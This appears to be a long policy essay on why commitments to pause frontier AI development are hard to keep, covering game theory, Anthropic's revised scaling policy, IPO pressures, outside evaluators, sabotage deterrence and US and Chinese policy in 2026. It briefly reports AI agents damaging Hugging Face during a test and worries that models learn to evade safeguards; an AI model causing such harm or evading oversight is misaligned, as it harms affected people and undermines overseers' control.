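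Evaluators inside the company could find out whether a training run had stopped if they could see the training schedule and the records of large computing jobs. Records of the kind that Larsen and Dean want companies to keep would also show what the chips did instead. Both companies have promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee, but Zvi Mowshowitz reports that neither has fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

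## Why would anyone keep a commitment when breaking it pays most?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves when to stop work in 2026 and when to resume. Promises to stop at some future threshold face time inconsistency, a problem that decades of research in economics and political science suggest is much worse in a sudden transition.

### Why good intentions are not enough

*Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, sets out the problem of time inconsistency, using a flood plain as one example. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that families would gain $20 million in total by building houses there instead of elsewhere. A flood would do $80 million of damage, and a levee to prevent it would cost $50 million. The best plan is for nobody to build, so the government announces that it will never pay for a levee. But once the houses are standing, the government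 builds the levee, because spending $50 million is better than losing $80 million. The families foresee this and build, which leaves the country $30 million worse off than if they had stayed away.

Everyone in the example is honest and well informed. The government breaks its word because it wants the best outcome at both dates. An AI company that sincerely promises to pause at a dangerous threshold could break its promise for the same reason, and rivals who expect it to do so will keep racing in the meantime.

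Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules that are slow to change, and suggested that new rules might take effect only after two years. If METR's time horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold in two years, so a rule that nobody could change might be badly out of date before it took effect.

### When power shifts too fast for a deal

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) considers two states, one of which is about to become much stronger. The declining state can fight now or accept a deal. The rising state would rather avoid a war, so it promises generous terms for later, but both know it will demand more once it is stronger. The most it can credibly offer is everything there is to divide today, plus whatever it would still concede tomorrow. If the declining state expects more than that from fighting now, it fights, even though a deal that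 both kept would leave both better off.

Peace breaks down in Powell's model when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

M₁(t) is what the rising state could secure by fighting at time t, and M₂(t) is the same for the declining state. B is the total value they have to divide if nobody fights, and δ is how much a payoff one period away is worth today. The left side measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right side is the value a war would destroy. No promise can keep the peace if power is about to shift by more than that value.

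Suppose the two states divide benefits worth 1 per period and δ is 0.9, so B is 10. A war now would leave the rising state with 3 and the declining state with 5, destroying 2. If the rising state could secure 6 by fighting next period, the left side is 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4, which exceeds 2, so the deal fails. The rising state can credibly offer only 1 today and 0.9 × (10 − 6) = 3.6 later, or 4.6 in all, while the declining state can get 5 by fighting. But if the same total shift took two periods, so that the rising state could secure 5 by fighting next period and 6 in the period after, it could offer about 5.1, and the deal would hold.

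In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper from the research groups GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this reasoning to the United States and its adversaries. Other governments may fear that powerful AI will let the United States threaten their survival, and may consider attacking first. It is far from clear that AI could ever give one country that much power, but the fear alone could be dangerous.

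Patell and Guest add that a country's intentions can change along with its power. New leaders take office, and current leaders may want more once they can get it. So an adversary who believes today's president may still doubt that the country will keep its promise.

### How much temptation can a deal survive?

Rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time have a reason to behave, because cheating today costs them cooperation later. Let a period be the time the others need to notice cheating and respond. Suppose cheating brings a one-time gain of G, and the cheater then loses L in every later period. If a payoff one period away is worth d times as much as the same payoff today, those losses add up to dL + d²L + d³L and so on, which equals L × d/(1 − d). A party that cares only about its own payoff therefore keeps the deal if

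G ≤ L × d/(1 − d).

With d at 0.95 the factor is 19, so the deal survives any temptation up to 19 times the loss per period.

This assumes that the others can still punish the cheater. Suppose instead that each period brings a 50% chance that the cheater's lead becomes decisive and ends the game. The weight of a future loss then halves with each period that passes, on top of the existing discount, so d falls to 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and the factor to about 0.9. A gain slightly smaller than one period's loss is now enough to break the deal. Even a 10% chance lowers the factor to 5.9.

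A sudden transition weakens promises in this way because it makes a decisive lead more likely before anyone can react. The calculation also leaves out the value of the lead itself, so the real temptation would be larger. Nobody has a good estimate of the chance that an AI lead would end the game, but the calculation shows why a company or state might keep an agreement for years while progress is steady and then break it within weeks.

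### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies have tried to make promises before they are tempted to break them. In a 2024 paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky described pledges of the form "if a model has capability X, we will have safeguards Y in place". A company would delay its work if the safeguards were not ready. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The policy committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind.

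Anthropic could get out of the pledge by revising the policy. The second version also let the company lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes safety goals, which it describes as non-binding, and grades itself on them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

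Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some safeguards for more capable models alone. The think tank RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

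Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and led the drafting of version 3, goes further in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), where he says he thinks the original pledge was a mistake. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to stop alone, at great cost and for little public benefit. He therefore felt enormous pressure inside the company to conclude that its models had not crossed them, though he does not think it made any unreasonable calls. The temptation to break a promise can therefore affect how people judge whether it has been triggered, before anyone openly breaks it.

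He also rejects the idea that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would prefer mutual restraint to a race. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, the repeated-game calculation gives little reason to expect those companies to keep an agreement, because they would lose nothing if it collapsed.

Critics replied that a company that can change a commitment at any time has not made one. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, several people objected that removing the pledge was different in kind from adjusting the safeguards as Anthropic learned more. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. Karnofsky answers that the policy always allowed revisions,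 and that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom.

The critics have the better case on that narrower dispute. In their GovAI summary, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that they would never move.

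Few of Anthropic's critics think it should have kept the pledge. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks dropping it was right, but wants people to hold the company to account for having made the promise. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting the change before crossing a threshold forced it to, but expects the reversal to make agreements between companies and with governments harder.

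Kydland and Prescott's theory fits part of this story. Anthropic dropped a promise as the date for keeping it approached. Karnofsky reports that the company's leaders thought models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years. But he says the company had also learned that tests would leave a long period in which nobody could show that a model was either safe or dangerous, whereas the government in the flood plain example learns nothing new. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company dropped a promise because it found a real flaw or because the promise became inconvenient, and this may damage trust as much as the broken promise itself.

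Karnofsky still thinks a company might be right to pause alone in some circumstances, which he has listed in a private document. The list might guide Anthropic, but it can't reassure rivals who haven't seen it.

Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and made a significant sacrifice by doing so. In November, Anthropic announced a voluntary delay of at least six weeks. This went beyond what its policy required, but it is probably too short to meet his test.

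### What a pause would cost a listed company

Anthropic's incentives to keep going grew during 2026. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Private sales of shares to companies such as Google and Nvidia brought the total to more than $107 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year at $16.3 billion, up 1,300% according to the prospectus.

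Anthropic also owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the year to September. A short pause in training would not waste the chips, because Anthropic could use them to serve customers. A long pause would be more dangerous, since customers could leave for a rival's better model while Anthropic still had to pay for the computing.

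Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, that it will lose to its rivals unless its models take over the work of improving themselves. But it also warns them that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Anthropic's unusual structure gives a pause some protection from shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company has a legal duty to balance profit against the public benefit, and that a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. The seven founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Investors who disliked a pause could sell their shares but would struggle to overrule it.

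The structure does much less to bind the founders. Their stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), so each 1% fall in the share price would cost them about $1.5 billion. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders may well care more about safety than money, as they say, but a rival deciding whether to trust them cannot see their motives.

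### Outsiders who would notice sooner

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but answer to someone else, could help with two of these problems. They could judge whether a model had crossed a threshold, which would reduce the pressure Karnofsky describes. They could also tell outsiders about a broken promise before it gave the company a large lead.

Version 3 is a partial solution. It requires outside experts to review Anthropic's risk reports in certain circumstances, with almost unrestricted access to the text, and to publish their conclusions. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require such a review, though it was running trials. The evaluators that Amodei promised in September would see more, because they would be present during the work. But in both cases the company invites the outsiders and could presumably withdraw the invitation. Expelling them would at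 least be a visible warning, but a law guaranteeing their access would be a stronger safeguard.

Agreements between states would need inspectors who could check chips and data centres. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that fairly simple methods would do much of this checking. Inspectors could work beside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them, and examine the hardware by hand, much as they do in banks and nuclear power plants. According to the article, this would make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. That is plausible for large runs in known buildings, but less so once better algorithms let someone train a dangerous model on a small cluster.

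The repeated-game calculation gives a rough estimate of the benefit of faster detection. Suppose that others now need three months to notice and respond to cheating, that d is 0.95 over three months, and that inspections cut the delay to one month. A cheater then gains for only a third as long and is less likely to have escaped by the time others respond. The table shows the ratio of the gain from cheating to the loss that follows, both measured over the same length of time, above which cheating becomes advantageous.

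| Chance every three months that the lead becomes decisive | Others respond after three months | Others respond after one month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 58 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 18.7 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 3.6 |

In the most dangerous case, faster detection means the deal can hold against a temptation to break it about four times as large, but the deal is still far weaker than one with slow detection and no risk of a decisive lead. The table also assumes that governments act as soon as inspectors report a violation, which they might not do if the evidence were ambiguous or the violator were powerful.

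### Raising the price, or removing the option

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. One way, which political scientists call tying hands, is to ensure that it would suffer more if it broke its word. For example, a president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and allies would punish a reversal.

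Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough on its own. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit them. Foreign governments punish broken promises in later dealings, but a country with overwhelming power might no longer need their cooperation. The penalty would have to outweigh everything even an aggressive government expected to gain, and a penalty that is large today could look trivial after years of AI-driven growth. Even a severe penalty can fail if a government can no longer afford to keep its promise, as happened when Argentina stopped holding the peso at one dollar.

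A firmer approach, called a foreclosure guarantee, is to make breaking the promise difficult or impossible. Limits built into hardware come closest to this. Under the hardwired pause, for instance, a government that changed its mind would first have to rebuild its supply of training chips, which would give other countries time to respond.

Patell and Guest's other options include writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, restricting who in government may use the most powerful systems, and changing the rules on who can take the country to war. They treat some ideas, such as systems that degrade automatically, as speculative. A government that also hoped to win the AI race might be reluctant to adopt any of these measures.

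Reassuring an adversary may be easier than this suggests, because the reassurance does not have to be complete. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a rival government sees a 50% chance that AI could ever give one country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would be that country, and a 50% chance that Washington would then use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. Multiplying these gives a 12.5% chance of such a threat. If the rival would risk a war only when that chance is above 10%, the United States needs to bring the third figure down from 50% to below 40%, which modest measures might achieve. As Patell and Guest point out, a rival that expects to catch up eventually also needs the promise to last only until then. However, a sudden jump in capability could quickly raise the first two figures, and the same measures would no longer be enough.

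### Would the threat of sabotage work better?

If promises are too weak, states might rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. A state that sought dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centres. They believe the AI superpowers are already in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let others see more of what happens inside them.

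The repeated game lacks a punishment that arrives before the lead becomes decisive, and sabotage would supply one. But the threat of sabotage is also time-inconsistent, because when the moment came, the threatening state would have to choose between tolerating an uncertain danger and attacking a nuclear power.

Mazarr argues in his RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that this makes the threat unbelievable. Neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither could be sure when the other's research had become dangerous enough to justify a war. Covert sabotage of a single project may be easier than he allows, given the flaws OpenAI found in its own research systems in September 2026. But the attacker would have to repeat an attack that delayed a rival by only a few weeks.

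Mazarr's more serious objection is that the arrangement would be unstable even if both sides believed the threats. Neither would know when the critical moment had come, so each would study the other's research with growing suspicion, and a misreading could start a war. He and two colleagues had earlier called this "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to establish that the company's progress had sped up, and foreign spies would probably know less. Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War reverses the logic of deterrence. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could strike back after an attack, whereas here each side would be threatening to strike first.

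Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI, keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind, and above all make its society and infrastructure harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, so that no single moment gives one side complete dominance. Under those conditions, Powell's inequality is least likely to hold and promises are easiest to believe. If he is wrong about the pace, the promises would weaken just as a first strike became more tempting. Dispersed data centres and well-defended power grids would still help, because they do not depend on anyone keeping their word.

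## Can one act work if the rest of policy does not support it?

Even a promise that everyone means to keep can fail if other policies work against it. *Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic* (Sargent and Wallace, 1981) shows how this happens when a central bank stops printing money but the government keeps running a deficit.

### Why tight money can fail

Suppose a government runs a yearly deficit of 2% of national output, before interest. The economy does not grow, and people hold money worth 20% of output however fast prices rise. If the central bank prints money to cover the whole deficit, inflation settles at about 11% a year.

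Now suppose the central bank prints nothing for ten years. Prices stay level, but the government has to borrow instead. If it pays interest at 5% above inflation, its debt reaches about 25% of output. If lenders then refuse to lend more, the central bank has to print enough to cover the deficit and the interest, about 3.3% of output a year. Inflation settles at about 19%. The ten years of stable prices have added roughly eight percentage points to inflation in every later year.

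Tight money can even raise inflation immediately, because people who expect high inflation later may hold less money now, which pushes up prices. *Recalculating Sargent and Wallace's Unpleasant Arithmetic using Interest Rates* (Werning, 2021) traces this result to inflation so high that raising it further brings the government less revenue. The 43% monthly inflation in the earlier hyperinflation example was this high.

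Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. If the economy grows faster than the interest on the debt, the government may be able to keep borrowing. In *Some Not-So-Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*, Dotsey (1996) fitted a model to the American economy and found only a small effect. But Cochrane (2023) points out that in a range of current models, higher interest rates lower inflation only if the government also tightens its budget.

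The outcome depends on whether the central bank or the government gives way. If the central bank can keep refusing to print money, the government eventually has to cut its deficit. Werning thinks independent central banks may have largely solved this problem in most advanced economies, at least for now.

### A pause while everything else pushes for speed

These economists' argument applies to AI only by analogy. A pause in training corresponds to tight money, and the investment, chip sales and research incentives that continue during the pause correspond to the deficit. If these keep the inputs to AI growing, overhang can cancel much of the delay, and stockpiling could even make the danger arrive sooner.

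Some of the pressure even takes the form of debt, since Anthropic would have to keep paying for its cloud computing throughout a pause.

However, a government that can no longer borrow has to print money, raise taxes, cut spending or default, whereas nobody has to train a model just because the chips exist. A pause could therefore last longer alongside conflicting policies than tight money can last alongside a deficit. It would last longest if it forced the other policies to change, as a truly independent central bank does.

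### What American policy supports in December 2026

The main federal commitment on frontier AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary, one-page document that President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then assesses these controls, and a committee of the company's board oversees the results.

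The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA. By the end of December, they are to form their internal teams, hire auditors, and announce a process for keeping models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance.

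These checks could reveal a dangerous model, but none of the four layers sets a condition under which a company must stop training it. No federal agency supervises the accord, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. The accord does say that turning the steps into law over time may make sense, as Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports.

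Companies made similar promises to the Biden administration from July 2023. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 of them whether they would keep their promises for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, and only some explicitly said yes. The companies had made some progress on security and testing while the pledges were in place, though it is unclear how much they would have made anyway.

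Trump's position has shifted. In September he called attempts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" and said he was a sufficient guardrail himself, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). In November, after Democrats won the midterm elections, he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and offered to work with Democrats. But he still opposed rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). About ten days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, he rejected "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA.

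These statements are consistent if Trump would accept checks on models but not slower progress. That position would also suit his economic aims, because he regards the industry as an engine of the American stock market, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). His policy therefore includes a push for speed, which a pause would have to overcome.

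Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and want to regulate AI, perhaps with some Republican support. Supporters of federal regulation have an updated bill, the FRONTIER Act, but sponsors must reintroduce any bill that the outgoing Congress does not pass by early January. Congress is also slow. In 2023 it passed only 27 bills that became law.

States have moved faster. California already requires frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Newer California proposals for emergency shutdowns and monitors inside laboratories would give officials more of the power and information that a pause needs. Congress could override state laws, although in 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a measure that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for years.

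### Can companies agree to slow down?

Trump wants AI companies to regulate themselves, but antitrust law may forbid them from agreeing to slow down. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat such an agreement as an illegal restriction of output, even if its purpose was safety.

One of the cases they cite, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), is discouraging. The society had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence.

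Holland & Knight thinks courts would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. But the second kind of agreement would not control the pace of development. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection, and the White House accord cannot add to that protection because it has no legal force.

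Congress could create an exemption for safety agreements, though the leading companies might use it to protect themselves from competition. It could also order a pause, so that companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with one another. The outside evaluators that Amodei proposes largely avoid the problem, because each company can admit them on its own.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

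The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has accepted a slowdown. In late September the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for serious incidents. The next meeting is due by November. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

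In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit. China's *Global Times* had already dismissed Amodei's plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

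The American government restricts sales of advanced chips to China but allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 under licence. If it paused AI training at American companies while these sales continued, it would slow those companies and add to a rival's computing power.

The incident channel could still help. A government that suddenly halted its own training would want to explain why before its rival suspected a trick. But the channel would work much better if the two sides had already agreed on what evidence to share.

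### The case for standing policy

Some researchers think governments should focus less on finding one decisive act and more on being able to act well repeatedly. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to spend heavily on their ability to regulate AI while imposing few restrictions for now. They argue that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what form this would take, and that some government oversight is inevitable. Because the necessary institutions take years to build, a government that waits for clear proof of danger will probably start too late.

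The proposed measures are confidential reports from developers, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, better security against theft, and new ways to hire experts. Much of this would take companies little effort. For example, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each email the government once every few months.

They also warn that lawmakers who act early can write the wrong threshold into law. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind one of its leading systems. That figure omits earlier experiments, so the comparison exaggerates the drop in cost. But if the governor had not vetoed SB 1047, legislators would have needed to pass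 another bill to change the threshold, whereas a regulator could have updated it much faster.

*A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* takes its title from John von Neumann, who in 1955 saw no single solution to the dangers of nuclear weapons and other new technologies. Watney, who wrote the paper and leads public policy at the funder Coefficient Giving, doubts that anyone knows which technical limits to lock in today. For example, two or three years ago AI safety researchers mostly wanted models to learn from published alignment research, but many now fear that this material also teaches models to evade safeguards.

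He would strengthen existing bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. He estimates that CAISI would need about $84 million a year to carry out Trump's own AI plan. Anthropic took in more than that on an average day in the first half of 2026.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more sceptical case for gradual policy. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly even when inventors move quickly. They would therefore make society more resilient to accidents and misuse rather than restrict who can build powerful models.

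This argument is mainly about how quickly people put AI to use, so faster progress inside AI companies does not refute it. The attack on Hugging Face is a more serious problem for the argument. The agents did the damage during a test, before any customer had adopted the model, so slow adoption offered no protection.

Standing policies may not last either. The Biden administration's reporting rule never took effect, because the government abandoned it after Trump revoked the order behind it. Leicht argues in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* that a policy too closely tied to one party becomes a target when the other returns to power. Disasters can also change public opinion quickly, as the Three Mile Island accident did by turning opinion against American nuclear power. A law with support from both parties would be harder to pass but more likely to survive.

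### What if the window is short?

Gradual policy could fail because it takes too long. The White House accord sets the deadline for companies' minimum internal standards 124 days after the signing. METR's time horizons would roughly double in that time if they kept doubling every four months. If full automation made progress ten times as fast, those 124 days would bring more than three years of progress at today's pace. No legislature could make a long sequence of small decisions at that speed.

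Watney partly accepts this. He thinks AI policy may change little for long periods and then a great deal at once, as American security policy did after the September 11 attacks. The United States also moved quickly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, creating NASA and the defence research agency now called DARPA within a year. He therefore wants well-tested proposals ready before such a moment, and thinks measures that seem radical today might be justified within a couple of years.

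But speed is also a reason to build institutions early. A pause ordered within a day would still need people who could recognise the danger, decide which work had to stop, and check that it had stopped. If officials began recruiting them only after the trigger, the time to act might run out before they finished.

### What would have to be in force on the day?

Suppose an evaluator at an AI company concludes that automated research has crossed a dangerous threshold. The table lists what a government would need to respond with a pause, and what the United States had in December 2026.

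| Needed on the day | Why it is hard to improvise | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with inside access | METR took eleven weeks to measure one company's speed-up | Companies choose whom to admit |
| A public body that can judge the evidence | Hiring and clearing experts can take years | CAISI, with too little money |
| Legal power to order a stop | New laws usually take months or years | No federal law written for this; proposals in California |
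| Rules on what stops and what may continue | Developers can shift work to whatever the rules omit | The accord covers monitoring, not stopping |
| Protection for companies that stop together | Antitrust exemptions need legislation | Partial exemptions for joint research |
| Contact with Beijing | Distrust is highest in a crisis | A channel with no clear rules for its use |

Winter and Bullock's proposals would fill the first two gaps well, but they deliberately leave out broad new emergency powers. Winter and Bullock fear that a government could use such powers to punish opponents or entrench itself, and cite the Department of War's contract dispute with Anthropic as a warning. The concern is reasonable, but without a legal power to order a stop, officials with better information might still only be able to watch the danger grow.

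A single act needs other institutions to support it. MacAskill's one-month pause, for example, would supply a date and an order to stop, but it would depend on a panel that could see inside the companies and on people who could check compliance.

Some other policies could follow later. Austria's prices stopped rising in 1922, about two years before its budget balanced, because people believed the budget would change. Similarly, a government might not have to reform every AI subsidy before a pause began, as long as companies and investors expected it to do so. But evaluators and legal powers must be in place when the pause begins, because expecting them next year does not help anyone stop a training run today.

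The most promising way to combine the two approaches is probably an if-then commitment, Winter and Bullock's term for a rule that takes effect only when a specified condition is met. Congress could decide in advance who judges the evidence, what must stop and who may appeal. It could also make the power expire after a few months unless Congress voted to renew it, to limit the scope for abuse. With a fixed end date, however, companies would know how long they had to wait before using new chips. To avoid repeating the mistake of combining tight money with a loose budget, the same law would have to limit how much training compute they could add during the pause.

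## How much depends on what rivals and the public believe?

An announcement might stop a developer from racing by changing what it expects its rivals to do. Whether this works depends on what the developer could gain by racing while the others held back.

### When a change of belief is enough

Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race, with made-up payoffs. If both slow down, each gets 4. A developer that slows down alone gets 0, and one that races gets 3 whatever its rival does. If a developer thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average, so it slows down only if p is at least 75%. An announcement that raises p from 60% to 80% raises the value of slowing down from 2.4 to 3.2, so the developer stops racing even though the payoffs haven't changed.

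Now suppose that racing is worth 5 when the rival slows down, perhaps because the rival's customers switch. Racing is then worth 3 + 2p on average, which is more than the 4p from slowing down for every possible p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the same announcement cannot make slowing down the better choice. At p = 80%, slowing down is still worth 3.2, but racing is worth 4.6.

More rivals make coordination harder. Suppose a developer has five rivals that decide independently, and slowing down benefits it only if all five slow down too. It would then have to think each rival at least 94% likely to slow down before doing so itself.

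### Which game are AI developers in?

Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes two people who disagree about the rivalry between AI companies. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond thinks the leading American companies feel locked into a prisoner's dilemma with one another and, to a lesser extent, with China. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denies that it is a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that the situation is so dangerous that stopping alone is rational, and that each person or lab that stops makes it easier for others to stop.

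The companies' behaviour in 2026 does not show whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. Rivals carried on when OpenAI and Anthropic held back training runs, as we would expect in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in a coordination game if they thought general restraint unlikely. A better test would be to see what a company does when it knows that its rivals have stopped for a long time, but nobody has run it.

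The answer probably depends on how dangerous each developer thinks racing is. Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to a developer, while racing against a slower rival is worth 5 if it goes well and nothing if it ends in disaster. Once the chance of disaster exceeds 20%, racing is worth less than 4 on average, and the developer prefers joint restraint to winning. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%, though he calls his numbers very approximate. His colleague Evan Hubinger has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Two people at the same company could therefore disagree about whether it should prefer joint restraint to winning.

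Beliefs about China change the payoff a developer expects from slowing down alone. mtslive, in *America First*, argues that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model, and that the case for global coordination depends on the premise that China might otherwise overtake the United States. If slowing down alone had a payoff of 2 instead of 0, a developer would need only a 50% chance that its rival would follow. But Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a widespread belief that the winner of the race will "rule the world", while coming second could mean annihilation. If slowing down alone had a payoff of −10, the developer would need a 93% chance. An announcement that raised its estimate of that chance from 60% to 80% would then not be enough, even though both sides would still prefer to slow down together.

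### How small doubts can decide the outcome

The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998 that tiny doubts can determine the outcome of a coordination game. They studied speculators attacking a currency, but the reasoning also applies to the two developers in the first example.

Let r be the payoff from racing, and suppose each developer can estimate r only with a small error. If r is above 4, racing is best whatever the rival does. A developer whose estimate is just under 4 would do slightly better if both slowed down than if it raced. But its rival's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, so there is a roughly even chance that the rival's estimate is above 4 and the rival races. The developer's expected payoff from slowing down is therefore only about 2, so it races too.

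A developer with a slightly lower estimate can predict this, and it races for the same reason. The argument repeats for lower and lower estimates until r reaches 2, where an even chance of cooperation is enough to make slowing down worthwhile. Both developers therefore race whenever r is clearly above 2, although they would be better off slowing down together at any r below 4. In the first example r was 3, so they would race.

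This makes private reassurance less useful. A developer may be nearly sure that its rival wants to slow down, but still doubt that the rival is equally sure about the developer's own intentions. A public commitment works better because each side knows that the other has heard it. Convincing evidence that racing is dangerous could also work. If it lowered r from 3 to 1.5, both developers would slow down despite their doubts.

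People may be less suspicious than the theory assumes. In laboratory experiments published in 2004, Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels found that giving people private instead of shared information about the payoffs made only a small difference. Those with shared information cooperated more than the theory predicted. But the participants were playing for modest sums, and a government that fears annihilation may well be more cautious.

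### Roosevelt and the dollar in 1933

Between 1929 and early 1933, American wholesale prices fell by about 40% and industrial production by roughly half. People who expected prices to keep falling had good reason to put off spending, which pushed prices down further. Temin and Wigmore (1988), in *The End of One Big Deflation*, apply Sargent's account of the 1920s stabilisations to falling prices. They explain the sudden recovery by President Franklin Roosevelt's change of policy, which they treat as the new regime.

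Roosevelt took the decisive step around 18 April, six weeks after taking office, when he backed a law that would let him lower the dollar's value in gold and banned private exports of gold. By July the dollar had fallen by 30% to 45% against most trading partners' currencies. Industrial shares doubled between March and July, and industrial production rose by 57%. When the recovery began, the money supply had not grown and Congress had not yet passed the main law on industrial recovery. Edwards, who studied how these events affected markets, also finds that leaving the gold standard moved prices before the ordinary monetary channels could have had any effect.

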